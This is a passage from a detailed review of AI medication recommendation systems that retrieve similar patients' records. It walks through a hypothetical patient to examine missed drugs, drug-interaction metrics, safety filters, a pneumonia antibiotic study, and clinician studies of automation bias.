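Doctors' prescriptions often fail these criteria. *Prevalence of potentially inappropriate prescribing in community-dwelling older adults* applied some of them to 3,619 older people in Ireland and found at least one possible omission in 36.2% and at least one potentially inappropriate drug in 31%. Omissions were more common in people with more chronic conditions. If a retrieval pool has similar gaps, some of the patients most like Mrs. Dunn will lack a drug that they, like her, needed, and a system that copies their treatment would repeat the omission.

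Few developers of medication recommendation systems have used these criteria, but *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) applies them to a system called SEMPA. SEMPA's lists broke STOPP criteria 58% less often than those of RETAIN, an early trained recommender, and included 34% more of the drugs that START calls for. One of the paper's examples of these drugs is an anticoagulant for atrial fibrillation, which was missing from Mrs. Dunn's list.

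This is promising, but the percentages are relative. An increase of 34% could mean going from 30% of the needed drugs to about 40%, or from 60% to about 80%. RETAIN is also a weak baseline, since several later recommenders outperform it in the tests by Kang and colleagues.

### Checks that would catch the omission

The most direct check is to match every active problem to a drug or to a stated reason for not giving one. For Mrs. Dunn it might look like this:

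| Active problem | Drug on the list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Levofloxacin | Matched |
| Heart failure | Furosemide, metoprolol | Matched, but ask about an ACE inhibitor |
| Type 2 diabetes | Insulin | Matched |
| Chronic kidney disease | None | Give a reason, and check every dose |
| Atrial fibrillation | None for this purpose | Ask about an anticoagulant |

The check works only if atrial fibrillation is in the first column. Software would therefore have to search old letters and summaries as well as the current diagnosis list, and a doctor would have to confirm which problems are still active. The software would also have to match drugs by purpose and dose, because matching by class would make heparin appear to cover atrial fibrillation.

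Doctors sometimes leave out a drug deliberately, so the check needs to accept reasons for an omission. Mrs. Dunn's doctor might hold back an ACE inhibitor, a common heart failure drug, until her kidneys are stable. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that failed to consider such context. The patient was frail and receiving palliative care, and had stopped aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier. For someone near the end of life, restarting drugs meant to prevent future disease may do more harm than good.

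A second check would review each current drug against the latest laboratory results and require a reason to continue, change or stop it. This would catch the metformin. Ordinary software could also apply individual START criteria, for example by flagging any patient with atrial fibrillation and a high stroke score who has no anticoagulant at a treatment dose.

These checks take time, and for a patient with a dozen diagnoses they could raise many questions that need no action. If a language model fills in the reasons, it may invent one that sounds plausible. If each reason had to come with a quotation from the record, a doctor or simple software could check that the supporting fact exists.

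Developers could test all of this by removing information from records. They could take the records of patients who receive an anticoagulant for atrial fibrillation, delete the drug, leave the diagnosis only in an old note, and count how often the system flags the missing drug. In a second set of records, they could delete the diagnosis as well and count how often the system suggests an anticoagulant when the record contains no reason for one.

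## Safety analyses of interacting and contraindicated drugs

A drug can suit a patient's disease and still be dangerous because of another drug the patient takes, another disease or an allergy. Retrieval from similar patients adds to this risk because the final list can combine drugs that none of those patients took together.

### A dangerous pair from two sound prescriptions

Suppose Mrs. Dunn's doctor confirms her atrial fibrillation, and she also has sharp chest pain when she breathes in, a common symptom of pneumonia. A system searches for each problem separately and, for atrial fibrillation, finds a man who takes warfarin, an anticoagulant. For pneumonia with chest pain, it finds a healthy 35-year-old who took ibuprofen. Each drug was reasonable for the patient who took it, but a model that takes one drug from each case would suggest both for Mrs. Dunn.

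Warfarin slows clotting. Ibuprofen can damage the stomach lining, and it weakens platelets, the blood cells that start a clot. Together they make a serious stomach bleed much more likely than warfarin does alone. Ibuprofen would be a poor choice for Mrs. Dunn even without warfarin, because it can worsen kidney disease and heart failure.

PACE-RAG could suggest warfarin and ibuprofen together because it extracts drugs separately for each search phrase, and its revision rules don't check whether the drugs are safe together. If Mrs. Dunn already took warfarin at home, the rules would keep it and could add ibuprofen because other patients with chest pain had received it. The table of counts by Agarwal and colleagues also scores each drug class separately. Copying one past patient's whole list would be slightly safer in this respect, since a doctor ordered those drugs during the same stay.

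*Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation* similarly criticizes recommenders that judge each drug separately. It proposes FLAME, a language model that adds or removes one drug at a time, so each choice can depend on the rest of the list.

### Different hazards need different checks

| Hazard | Example for Mrs. Dunn | Facts a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-drug interaction | Ibuprofen with warfarin | Every drug she takes, and when |
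| Drug-disease contraindication | Metformin with an eGFR of 22 | Diagnoses and laboratory values |
| Allergy | Amoxicillin-clavulanate | Which drug caused the reaction, and what happened |
| Duplicate therapy | Carvedilol added to metoprolol, another beta blocker | The purpose of each drug |
| Wrong dose | Levofloxacin at the full dose | Dose and kidney function |

The usual safety measure in this field, the drug-drug interaction (DDI) rate, covers only the first row. A list with both metformin and amoxicillin-clavulanate could have a DDI rate of zero.

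### The DDI rate

A list of n drugs contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If a reference database marks k of those pairs as interacting, then

DDI rate = k / [n(n − 1)/2].

Researchers calculate this for each patient and average the results, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *RES-MR*, a paper on a safety-trained language model.

A system can lower its DDI rate by suggesting too many drugs. Suppose Mrs. Dunn's list has four drugs, and the database marks only warfarin and ibuprofen as interacting. Four drugs make six pairs, so the DDI rate is 1/6, or 0.17. If a system adds four harmless products, such as a skin cream and artificial tears, the list has 28 pairs and the rate falls to 1/28, or 0.04, but Mrs. Dunn is just as likely to bleed as before.

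The rate also gives every interaction the same weight. *REFINE*, a paper on a recommender that also considers doses, criticizes earlier systems for treating all interactions as equally severe. Reporting the share of patients with at least one severe interaction would avoid both problems, because adding harmless drugs would not change that share.

### PACE-RAG and the doctors' own rates

Huh and colleagues calculated DDI rates for three methods and for the prescriptions that doctors had written.

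| Source of the list | DDI rate, MIMIC-IV | DDI rate, Parkinson's |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.0696 | 0.2359 |
| Language model, no similar patients | 0.0535 | 0.2624 |
| TreatRAG | 0.0566 | 0.2360 |
| PACE-RAG | 0.0635 | 0.2300 |

On MIMIC-IV, PACE-RAG's rate was 19% higher than that of the language model without similar patients' records, but on the Parkinson's data it was 12% lower. Retrieval therefore had no consistent effect on this measure.

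The much higher rates in the Parkinson's data don't mean that those patients faced more interactions, because their drug lists are short. The paper counts a prescription as complex if it has more than two drugs in the Parkinson's data, compared with more than 15 in MIMIC-IV. A list of three drugs has three possible pairs, so a rate of 0.2359 means less than one flagged pair (0.7). A list of 13 drugs has 78 possible pairs, so a rate of 0.0696 means about five flagged pairs (5.4).

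PACE-RAG's rate is below the doctors' rate in both datasets, and Huh and colleagues conclude that its safety risk is comparable or lower. This conclusion goes further than the numbers allow, for several reasons:

- Doctors often accept an interaction on purpose and monitor the patient. Neurologists, for example, may combine levodopa with another Parkinson's drug even though the two can add to each other's side effects.
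- A system can avoid an interaction by leaving out a drug the patient needs. PACE-RAG suggested only 46% of the recorded drugs on MIMIC-IV.
- The doctors' lists on MIMIC-IV cover whole stays, so some of their flagged pairs are drugs that the patient never took at the same time.
- The lower rate could include more dangerous pairs. Avoiding three mild interactions and adding warfarin with ibuprofen would improve the score.

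The difference on the Parkinson's data is also small, at 0.0059, and comes from only 64 patients.

Chung and colleagues did not measure drug interactions in ARMED's lists, so ARMED's higher F1 on MIMIC-IV does not show whether the drugs it suggests are safer together than PACE-RAG's.

### Disputed interaction data

Many published drug-drug interaction (DDI) rates are based on TWOSIDES, a database of drug pairs statistically associated with side effects. Such an association can arise because the drugs interact or because patients who take both are sicker.

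*HiRef* (Chok, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a trained recommender, argues that drug–drug interaction (DDI) rates from TWOSIDES may not reflect real safety in MIMIC. Doctors at the hospital often ordered pairs that the database marks as harmful, so a model that strictly avoids those pairs would contradict ordinary practice. The paper leaves the DDI rate out of its main results and reports it in an appendix, along with a version that counts only flagged pairs absent from the doctors' prescriptions in the test data.

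| Method on MIMIC-IV | DDI rate | Rate for pairs doctors did not use |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP | 0.1261 | 0.00006 |
| HiRef | 0.0924 | 0.00009 |
| GAMENet | 0.0773 | 0.00039 |
| SafeDrug | 0.0659 | 0.00006 |

The models' ranking depends on the measure used. LEAP, an early recommender, has the highest drug-drug interaction (DDI) rate of the four models but ties for the lowest on the alternative measure. GAMENet looks safer than HiRef by DDI rate but much worse by the alternative measure. Doctors also ordered almost all the drug pairs flagged in HiRef's lists.

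The objection is a good reason not to treat every flagged pair as an error. But the alternative measure does not count a pair if it appears in the doctors' test prescriptions, even if the order was a mistake or the patient took the drugs on different days. If one patient in the test data has both warfarin and ibuprofen on record, the measure would not count that pair on Mrs. Dunn's list. The alternative therefore also measures agreement with doctors and has the same weaknesses.

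DDI rates from different papers are also hard to compare. SafeDrug's rate on MIMIC-IV is 0.066 in the HiRef paper and 0.110 in the RES-MR paper, which uses interactions from DrugBank, a drug reference database. The papers also use different drug lists, one of 131 classes and the other of 743 individual drugs.

Grouping drugs into classes adds further errors. Wang, Wu and colleagues (*SafeRx-Agent*, 2026) argue that third-level ATC classes overstate risk, because an interaction may affect only some of the drugs in a class. For example, levofloxacin can strengthen the effect of warfarin but has no such well-known interaction with heparin. Warfarin and heparin are both in class B01A, so a class-level check could raise a false alarm about Mrs. Dunn's heparin.

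Checking for interactions by class can also miss a dangerous combination. Aspirin used to prevent clots is in class B01A, as is warfarin. Taking the two together increases the risk of bleeding, but the class appears only once on the list, so there is no pair to count.

SafeRx-Agent uses fourth-level codes, which separate aspirin, warfarin and heparin but not heparin and enoxaparin. Counting pairs of active ingredients would separate those two as well, but the resulting rates would not be comparable with class-level rates because the list would contain different pairs.

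### A risk limit for each patient

RES-MR tries to fit safety limits to the individual patient. Wang and colleagues first trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to explain and reproduce recorded prescriptions. They then trained it further with rewards for matching the record and penalties for risk. One penalty is the DDI rate. The other uses a personal limit, which the system sets in three steps:

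1. It looks up drugs that a medical knowledge graph lists as contraindicated for the patient's conditions.
2. It calculates how closely each of the patient's past drugs resembles those drugs in its risks.
3. It sets the limit at the 90th percentile of these scores. A suggested drug that scores above the limit adds to the penalty.

Past prescriptions are meant to show how much risk the patient's doctors were willing to accept. But the calculation includes the drugs a patient received and not what happened afterward. If the record of an old hospital stay includes the penicillin that made Mrs. Dunn's face swell, that drug could raise her limit. So could her metformin, which was safe only while her kidneys worked better.

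The penalties reduced flagged interactions without reducing agreement with doctors. On MIMIC-III, the drug-drug interaction (DDI) rate fell from 0.151 before this second stage of training to 0.103 after it, while Jaccard similarity with the recorded prescriptions rose from 0.267 to 0.280. When Wang and colleagues made the penalties very heavy, however, agreement fell sharply because the model recommended too few drugs.

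They also propose a Risk Intrusion Score, the average amount by which suggested drugs exceed the patient's limit. RES-MR had the lowest score on MIMIC-III, at 0.127, compared with 0.131 to 0.161 for the other methods. This is weak evidence of safety, because RES-MR's training penalized drugs for exceeding the same limit.

### Testing whether models use patient facts

*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a narrower task. A model receives one prescription and a patient profile with 20 fields, including allergies, organ function and current drugs. It must decide whether the prescription is safe and identify any risks from 17 categories, including interactions, allergies, kidney impairment and dose.

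The benchmark has 5,001 invented scenarios for 87 common drugs. A language model wrote them from drug reference documents, and medical students checked about 10%. About half of the safe cases look risky, which penalizes a model that flags every patient with a long problem list.

Models without special training made little use of the profile, and removing it barely changed their accuracy. MedGemma, a small medical model, caught 92.3% of unsafe prescriptions but also flagged 38.6% of safe ones. Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters and was the largest model in the comparison, caught 88.1% and flagged 33.4%. The comparison does not include the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

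Training on the profiles helped considerably, even though the test drugs were not in the training data. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Version of Qwen3-14B | Unsafe prescriptions caught | Safe prescriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 83.2% | 15.0% |
| Trained on explained cases | 96.6% | 13.4% |
| Also trained to write out a check of each risk | 96.0% | 7.2% |

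Writing the check seems to matter, because false alarms stayed at about the earlier level when Khosravi and colleagues instead put a ready-made check in the prompt.

Allergies were harder because a model has to connect the recorded reaction to related drugs. Additional training with rewards raised Qwen3-8B's F1 for identifying allergies and adverse reactions from 43.7% to 68.7%, so even the improved model made many mistakes.

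The invented profiles are also tidier than hospital records. On real patient data, the trained models found most of the hazards defined by the researchers' rules, but only 27% to 41% of the risk categories they flagged were correct.

### Checking the list after the model writes it

SafeRx-Agent adds a safety filter to the end of a medication recommendation system. Several language-model agents first propose drugs for different medical specialties, and another model call combines their lists. Software then looks up each drug in two tables, one of interactions from TWOSIDES and one of contraindications from American drug labels. For every match, a language model reads the patient's record and decides whether to keep or remove the drug.

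Wang and colleagues tested the SafeRx-Agent filter on MIMIC-IV with two commercial models.

| Average per patient | GPT-5.2, no filter | GPT-5.2, filter | Claude Sonnet 4.6, no filter | Claude Sonnet 4.6, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs suggested | 8.71 | 6.18 | 15.80 | 14.40 |
| Precision | 0.449 | 0.521 | 0.356 | 0.361 |
| Recall | 0.384 | 0.316 | 0.552 | 0.510 |

Multiplying precision by the number of suggestions gives the average number of suggestions that matched the record. With GPT-5.2, this average fell from 3.91 to 3.22, so doctors had ordered about 0.69 of the 2.53 drugs removed per patient (27%). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they had ordered about 0.42 of the 1.40 drugs removed (30%).

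Most of the removed drugs were therefore not in the patients' records, which is encouraging. But the records can't show whether removing the others prevented harm or left a disease untreated. The filter also can't add a replacement, so if it removed ibuprofen from Mrs. Dunn's list, it would not suggest acetaminophen for her pain.

The filter can keep a flagged drug if the patient has taken it before. This makes sense for an interaction the patient has tolerated for years, but the filter could also keep metformin for a patient whose kidneys have since failed.

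### Similar cases, guidelines and rules for pneumonia

*Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (2026) describes a system that draws on similar patients, guidelines and doctors' rules. The study included 331 patients hospitalized with pneumonia in Beijing, 233 from one hospital and 98 from another. It excluded patients with confirmed COVID-19 pneumonia.

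 The system receives the admission notes and seven measures of liver and kidney function. It adds three kinds of information to the prompt:

- **Similar cases.** A language model summarizes each past record, including allergies, earlier drugs and the severity of any abnormal laboratory results. An embedding search then finds the five closest summaries and the antibiotics those patients received.
- **Guidelines.** The researchers turned pneumonia guidelines into a graph with 1,637 entities and 2,077 links, such as "contraindicated in" and "dose adjustment for".
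- **Rules.** Doctors wrote rules about severity, likely bacteria, unsuitable combinations, and liver and kidney function.

This search uses facts that diagnosis lists leave out, such as Mrs. Dunn's allergy and kidney function. The standard for correct answers is also better than in most MIMIC-IV tests, because two respiratory physicians reviewed the admission records and laboratory results and chose a reference treatment for each patient, instead of accepting the recorded orders unchecked.

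The first hospital's data supplied a training set and a test set of 70 patients. All 98 patients from the second hospital formed the external test set. The table gives F1 scores for DeepSeek-V3, the best of the three language models in the study.

| Test and method | Antibiotic | Antibiotic with dose, frequency and route |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital, model alone | 0.491 | 0.408 |
| First hospital, full system | 0.811 | 0.754 |
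| Second hospital, model alone | 0.416 | 0.313 |
| Second hospital, full system | 0.861 | 0.850 |

The large gains at both hospitals are good evidence that the added information helped DeepSeek-V3 choose treatments closer to the physicians' reference. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable and might gain less.

The higher score at the second hospital may reflect differences in patients and prescribing rather than an improvement in the system. Quinolones, the class that includes levofloxacin, made up 72% of the antibiotics there, compared with 53% in the first hospital's test set. Fewer patients had liver or kidney problems, and treatments were simpler. Always suggesting the most common quinolone might also have scored well, but the study does not include that comparison.

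The researchers removed parts of the system to find out what each contributed at the first hospital.

| Information in the prompt | Antibiotic | With dose, frequency and route |
|---|---|---|
| Similar cases only | 0.625 | 0.566 |
| Guidelines only | 0.645 | 0.564 |
| Rules only | 0.723 | 0.623 |
| Rules and guidelines | 0.716 | 0.595 |
| Rules and similar cases | 0.784 | 0.712 |
| All three | 0.811 | 0.754 |

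Rules were the most useful single addition. Adding similar cases to the rules improved results further, especially for doses. Guidelines helped only when similar cases were also included. With 70 patients, the confidence intervals are wide, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Respiratory physicians reviewed 45 of the system's errors and judged 43 safe but not ideal and two potentially unsafe. In both potentially unsafe cases, the system had not sufficiently accounted for liver or kidney function, even though the prompt contained the laboratory values and rules about them. Because the physicians reviewed only errors, these figures don't measure the risk across all patients.

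Patients with liver or kidney problems, for whom a wrong dose matters most, also had a lower F1 for the full prescription than other patients (0.706 against 0.794), although the confidence intervals overlapped.

The study relied on past records and did not measure whether patients recovered faster. The data lacked reliable body weights, so the researchers could not fully test weight-based doses. The prompt listed drugs in order of how often doctors use them, which may have steered the model toward common choices.

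### What rules miss

The pneumonia system puts its rules in the prompt, but a language model can fail to follow them. Ordinary software can enforce a rule after the model has written its list. For example, it could block every penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, no matter how many similar patients received one.

Even an enforced rule depends on what the record contains. If Mrs. Dunn's allergy appears only in an old note, a rule that checks only coded allergies will not block amoxicillin-clavulanate. If she buys ibuprofen without a prescription, an interaction checker may have no record of it.

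A simple rule can also block good treatment, because doctors use the word "allergy" for anything from nausea to a life-threatening reaction. A rule that bans every antibiotic related to the one recorded as an allergy might needlessly stop Mrs. Dunn from receiving ceftriaxone.

Checking drugs in pairs can also obscure the risk of a larger combination. Ibuprofen, furosemide and an ACE inhibitor can together cause sudden kidney damage, but a checker may show three separate warnings about pairs and none about the combination of all three, which is the main danger.

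Adding rules catches more hazards but also produces more warnings. This can lead to alert fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after seeing many that don't matter. Garza and colleagues observed that clinicians often override irrelevant or vague alerts, which suggests that alert fatigue is already a problem with hospital software.

A checker that matched the best results from MedGuardBench would still give many false warnings. If 50 of 1,000 prescriptions were unsafe, a checker that performed as well as the best version of Qwen3-14B would catch 48 of them and wrongly flag about 68 of the 950 safe ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false. For a patient with 12 safe drugs, the chance of at least one false warning would be 1 − 0.928¹², or 59%, if the errors were independent.

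A hospital could interrupt doctors only for the most serious hazards and show the rest as notes beside the drug. For Mrs. Dunn, the system would require the doctor to choose another painkiller or give a reason for combining ibuprofen with warfarin. For levofloxacin with warfarin, it could show a reminder to test her clotting more often, since doctors can use the two together with monitoring. Someone still has to decide which hazards justify an interruption, and too short a list will let serious errors through.

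## Studies with clinicians

A suggested drug list affects Mrs. Dunn only if her doctor acts on it, and tests on past records can't show what the doctor would do. As of early December 2026, no prospective trial of a system that suggests drugs from similar patients' records appears to have been published. The closest evidence comes from specialists' ratings of PACE-RAG's answers, studies of other kinds of AI advice, and a hospital service that answered doctors' questions by looking up similar patients.

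### Specialists' ratings of PACE-RAG

Huh and colleagues asked three Parkinson's specialists to compare PACE-RAG with TreatRAG and with a system that retrieves guidelines. Each comparison covered 30 cases from the Korean clinic. For each case, the specialists saw the patient's record and two anonymous answers, each with a prescription and the reasons for it. On each of six criteria, including accuracy, safety and overall preference, they chose the better answer or called a tie.

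Overall, the specialists preferred PACE-RAG in 43% of judgments and TreatRAG in 31%, with ties in the other 26%. These percentages are consistent with 90 judgments (three specialists each judging 30 cases), split 39, 28 and 23. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 39 to 28, excluding ties, would occur by chance more than one time in five. The evidence is probably weaker than this suggests, because the three judgments of each case are not independent.

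Huh and colleagues report a combined "Win/Tie rate" of 76% against the guideline system. This result looks stronger, but counting ties as successes raises both systems' scores, and two identical systems would each score 100%. Counted the same way, PACE-RAG scores 69% against TreatRAG, and TreatRAG scores 57% against PACE-RAG.

A preference for one answer is also weak evidence that it is safe, even though safety was one of the criteria. The specialists judged which of two answers was less likely to cause harm, and both could be dangerous. Suppose one list for Mrs. Dunn keeps her metformin, and another keeps it and adds amoxicillin-clavulanate. The specialists would prefer the first list, although her doctor should use neither. If both lists left out the anticoagulant she needs, the specialists might rate them equally.

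Thirty cases are also too few to reliably find uncommon errors. If a system made a dangerous mistake in one case out of 20, a sample of 30 would contain no such mistake about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). The specialists rated the written reasons along with the drugs, so a clear explanation could lead them to favor a mediocre prescription.

A better safety test would have the specialists write their own prescription first, then mark every harmful drug and every omission in the system's list. Huh and colleagues call PACE-RAG a research prototype and say that any real use would require prospective validation and professional oversight.

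### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion when one's own judgment would have been better. For example, a doctor who would otherwise have stopped a patient's metformin might continue it because the system suggested it.

Researchers can measure this by deliberately giving clinicians some wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes such an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

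| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect was smaller among more experienced radiologists but did not disappear. The table probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it compares them with right suggestions rather than with unaided work. Some of the gap exists because right suggestions helped the radiologists.

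*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study in which wrong AI advice lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below their baseline. According to the review, correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. This figure probably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

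*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested automation bias among radiology residents in a randomized simulation that used invented breast-imaging cases and advice from a language model. More training had a strong protective effect (odds ratio 0.09), but the study had only 20 residents.

These experiments are good evidence that wrong advice can mislead trained clinicians, but they concern diagnosis and risk assessment rather than prescribing, and they don't test retrieval from similar patients. The effect on prescribing could be smaller, because a doctor usually has a treatment in mind before opening the software. It could also be larger for some errors, because a wrongly continued drug is already familiar from the patient's old medication list, and a missing drug leaves the doctor no suggestion to question.

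### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant experiment on retrieval. The researchers built CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and published case reports and cites them in its answers. CORA does not search a hospital's records for similar patients. The case reports describe real patients, but an author chose each case and wrote it up for other doctors to learn from.

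Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, many of them about diagnosis or treatment. For every question, the physician:

1. recorded an answer without help;
2. read CORA's answer and its sources;
3. rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether that answer seemed correct;
4. kept or changed the original answer.

With CORA, average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Prescribing errors vary in seriousness. The benefit is clear if the new errors were as harmful as those CORA corrected, but it would disappear if they were about five times as harmful.

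The researchers did not plant any of CORA's mistakes. The table covers the decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: took CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

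When CORA was wrong and no source seemed to support it, physicians almost always kept their correct answer. When a source did seem to support it, they abandoned the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Physicians abandoned 17 correct answers in total after wrong advice.

The citations may not have caused the change. The physicians judged the sources themselves, and those whom CORA had already persuaded may have rated its sources more generously. The sample of 23 is also small, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%. A stronger test would be to show some physicians a wrong answer with citations and others the same answer without them.

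Physicians also had good reason to trust CORA's answers when a source supported them. On questions that three physicians rated, these answers were right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% for answers without a supporting source. Across all 219 decisions in the table, the physicians' final answers were correct 141 times, but they would have been correct 171 times if the physicians had always taken CORA's answer.

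Deferring to an assistant can be sensible when it is right far more often than the user. Current similar-patient systems have not been shown to be that reliable. For example, about half of the drug classes in ARMED's lists were not in the patient's record, and nobody has shown that most of these additional classes were good choices.

### Assistants in trials and in clinics

Several randomized trials have asked whether doctors do better with a general language model. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarizes three of them:

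- In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources.
- In a 2025 trial on managing patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.
- In a 2026 trial, doctors diagnosed better with AI, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own.

Doctors with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone in any of the three trials. The trials covered general medical advice, not suggestions drawn from similar patients.

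Studies of assistants in working clinics give a better idea of what happens under time pressure. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes an assistant that 16 primary care clinics in Kenya used inside their record software in 2024. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 patient records.

The assistant's advice on managing patients agreed with local guidelines in 99% of the records, but the reviewers still found an actively harmful recommendation in 115 encounters (7.8%). Sixty-seven of the harmful recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes. However, clinicians fully removed a risk from their own first notes in 118 encounters.

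These counts suggest that the assistant prevented more risks than it introduced, but they don't measure how serious the risks were or what happened to the patients. The study also had no comparison group, and clinicians might have planned some of the 67 harmful actions anyway or corrected some of the 118 risks without help. In 62% of encounters, clinicians didn't change their notes.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that had a comparison group and randomly assigned clusters instead of individual patients. The trial found no evidence of a difference in correct antibiotic use (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55) or in incorrect prescribing of malaria drugs (odds ratio 0.76, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 3.43). These intervals are too wide to rule out an important benefit or harm.

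Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts, which the assistant issued when it classified the clinician's documentation as incorrect or harmful. They rated 91.8% of its outputs definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these encounters, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' decisions justified in 28.4%.

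In this trial, ignoring good advice may have been a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. Alert fatigue is one possible reason clinicians ignored good advice. A system that makes good suggestions when tested on past records may still have little effect if clinicians don't use its suggestions.

In both studies, the assistant commented on what the clinician had written about the current patient, so neither result should count as evidence for or against retrieving the records of similar patients.

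### Does showing "patients like yours" help?

In the earlier example of majority bias, six of seven similar patients received amoxicillin-clavulanate. If a system showed Mrs. Dunn's doctor all seven cases, the doctor might notice that the only patient with her allergy received levofloxacin. The best argument for showing cases is that they give the doctor specific facts like this to compare. Given only the drug's name, or a true but general explanation such as "first-line treatment for pneumonia," the doctor could miss that the drug is wrong for Mrs. Dunn.

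The CORA results partly support this argument. Physicians corrected 64.6% of their wrong answers when they found a source that supported CORA's answer, and 23.9% when they did not. Retrieval raised GPT-5's score on the benchmark questions only from 92.7% to 93.0%, so the main value of sources with such an accurate model would be to let doctors check its answers.

Similar patients are a weaker check than guidelines. If a source doesn't support CORA's answer, the physician has reason to doubt it. But a system that copies drugs from retrieved cases will nearly always have a case where the patient received the drug, whether the suggestion is good or bad. Garza and colleagues' consistency rate has the same weakness, since one similar patient is enough to justify a suggestion.

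Prescribers can also mistake the similar cases for recommendations from experienced colleagues. Even if six of seven similar patients received a drug, and each of their doctors was right to prescribe it, suggesting it for Mrs. Dunn would still be dangerous because those patients didn't have her allergy.

Studies of other kinds of explanations give little reason to think that doctors would reliably detect this. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

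Physicians can also trust a model more when its reasoning seems sound. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians preferred the visible reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model in 265 of 315 cases. They ranked its final answer as the one they would most rely on in 57.7% of those 265 cases, compared with 2% of the 50 cases in which they rejected its reasoning. They also trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some correct ones.

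*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. To check the seven similar patients properly, Mrs. Dunn's doctor would have to look up allergies, kidney function and earlier drugs in each record. During a busy shift, the doctor may read only the count of six out of seven.

A bare list of similar patients seems more likely to make doctors accept more suggestions overall than to help them tell good ones from bad. This is an inference from other kinds of assistant, so it could be wrong. How the list is displayed probably matters a lot. It could start with how the similar patients differ from the current one ("none of these six patients had a penicillin allergy") and give as much space to those who received another drug as to those who received the suggested one. The system could also ask for the doctor's own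 plan before showing its suggestion, as CORA did, though this would slow down every prescription.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give doctors the same prescribing cases with no suggestion, a suggestion alone, a suggestion with similar patients, or a suggestion with similar patients and how they differ from the patient being treated. Some of the suggestions in each of the last three groups would be wrong. The best display would lead doctors to accept more of the right suggestions without accepting more of the wrong ones.

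### A consultation service that reported outcomes

Stanford has tried a different way of using similar patients' records. *It is time to learn from patients like mine* (Gombar, Callahan and colleagues, 2019) proposes a consultation service for situations in which guidelines give no clear answer. A doctor sends a question, and a team of medical and data experts summarizes what happened to similar patients.

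The idea dates from a 2014 article that called it the "Green Button". According to Shah Lab's *Informatics Consultation Service at Stanford*, each report described the similar patients, the treatments their doctors chose and the outcomes. The study ended in August 2019 after 100 requests from 53 users. The team fulfilled 83 of them, with these results:

| Result of the consultation | Number |
|---|---|
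| Guided further research | 52 |
| Led to follow-up investigations | 17 |
| Directly informed patient care | 10 |

Only about one in eight of the fulfilled requests directly informed a patient's care. Slides from November 2019 give a different total, 150 consultations, perhaps because they cover a different period (NIH Collaboratory, 2019). Neither count measures whether patients did better because their doctors requested a consultation.

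The Stanford reports differ from a similar-patient prescribing system in three ways that matter to a doctor. They include outcomes, while TreatRAG, PACE-RAG and ARMED pass on only what doctors ordered. People check the analysis, and the reports leave the choice to the doctor. "The service doesn't tell physicians what to do," Robert Harrington, a Stanford professor of medicine, says in Stanford Medicine's *Data dealers*.

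Including patients' outcomes does not remove confounding by indication. In the earlier pneumonia example, a report with only the total death rates would make the worse antibiotic look better, because the better one went mostly to the sickest patients. An expert could notice this and compare patients of equal severity. Software that adds outcomes to a prompt without comparing patients this way could be more misleading than software that leaves outcomes out, because the death rates would look like proof that one drug is better.

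The service also relies on a team of people, who can study an unusual question but can't write a report for each of the dozen drugs on every patient's list. Shah's group has since started a company, Atropos Health, to offer the approach nationally.

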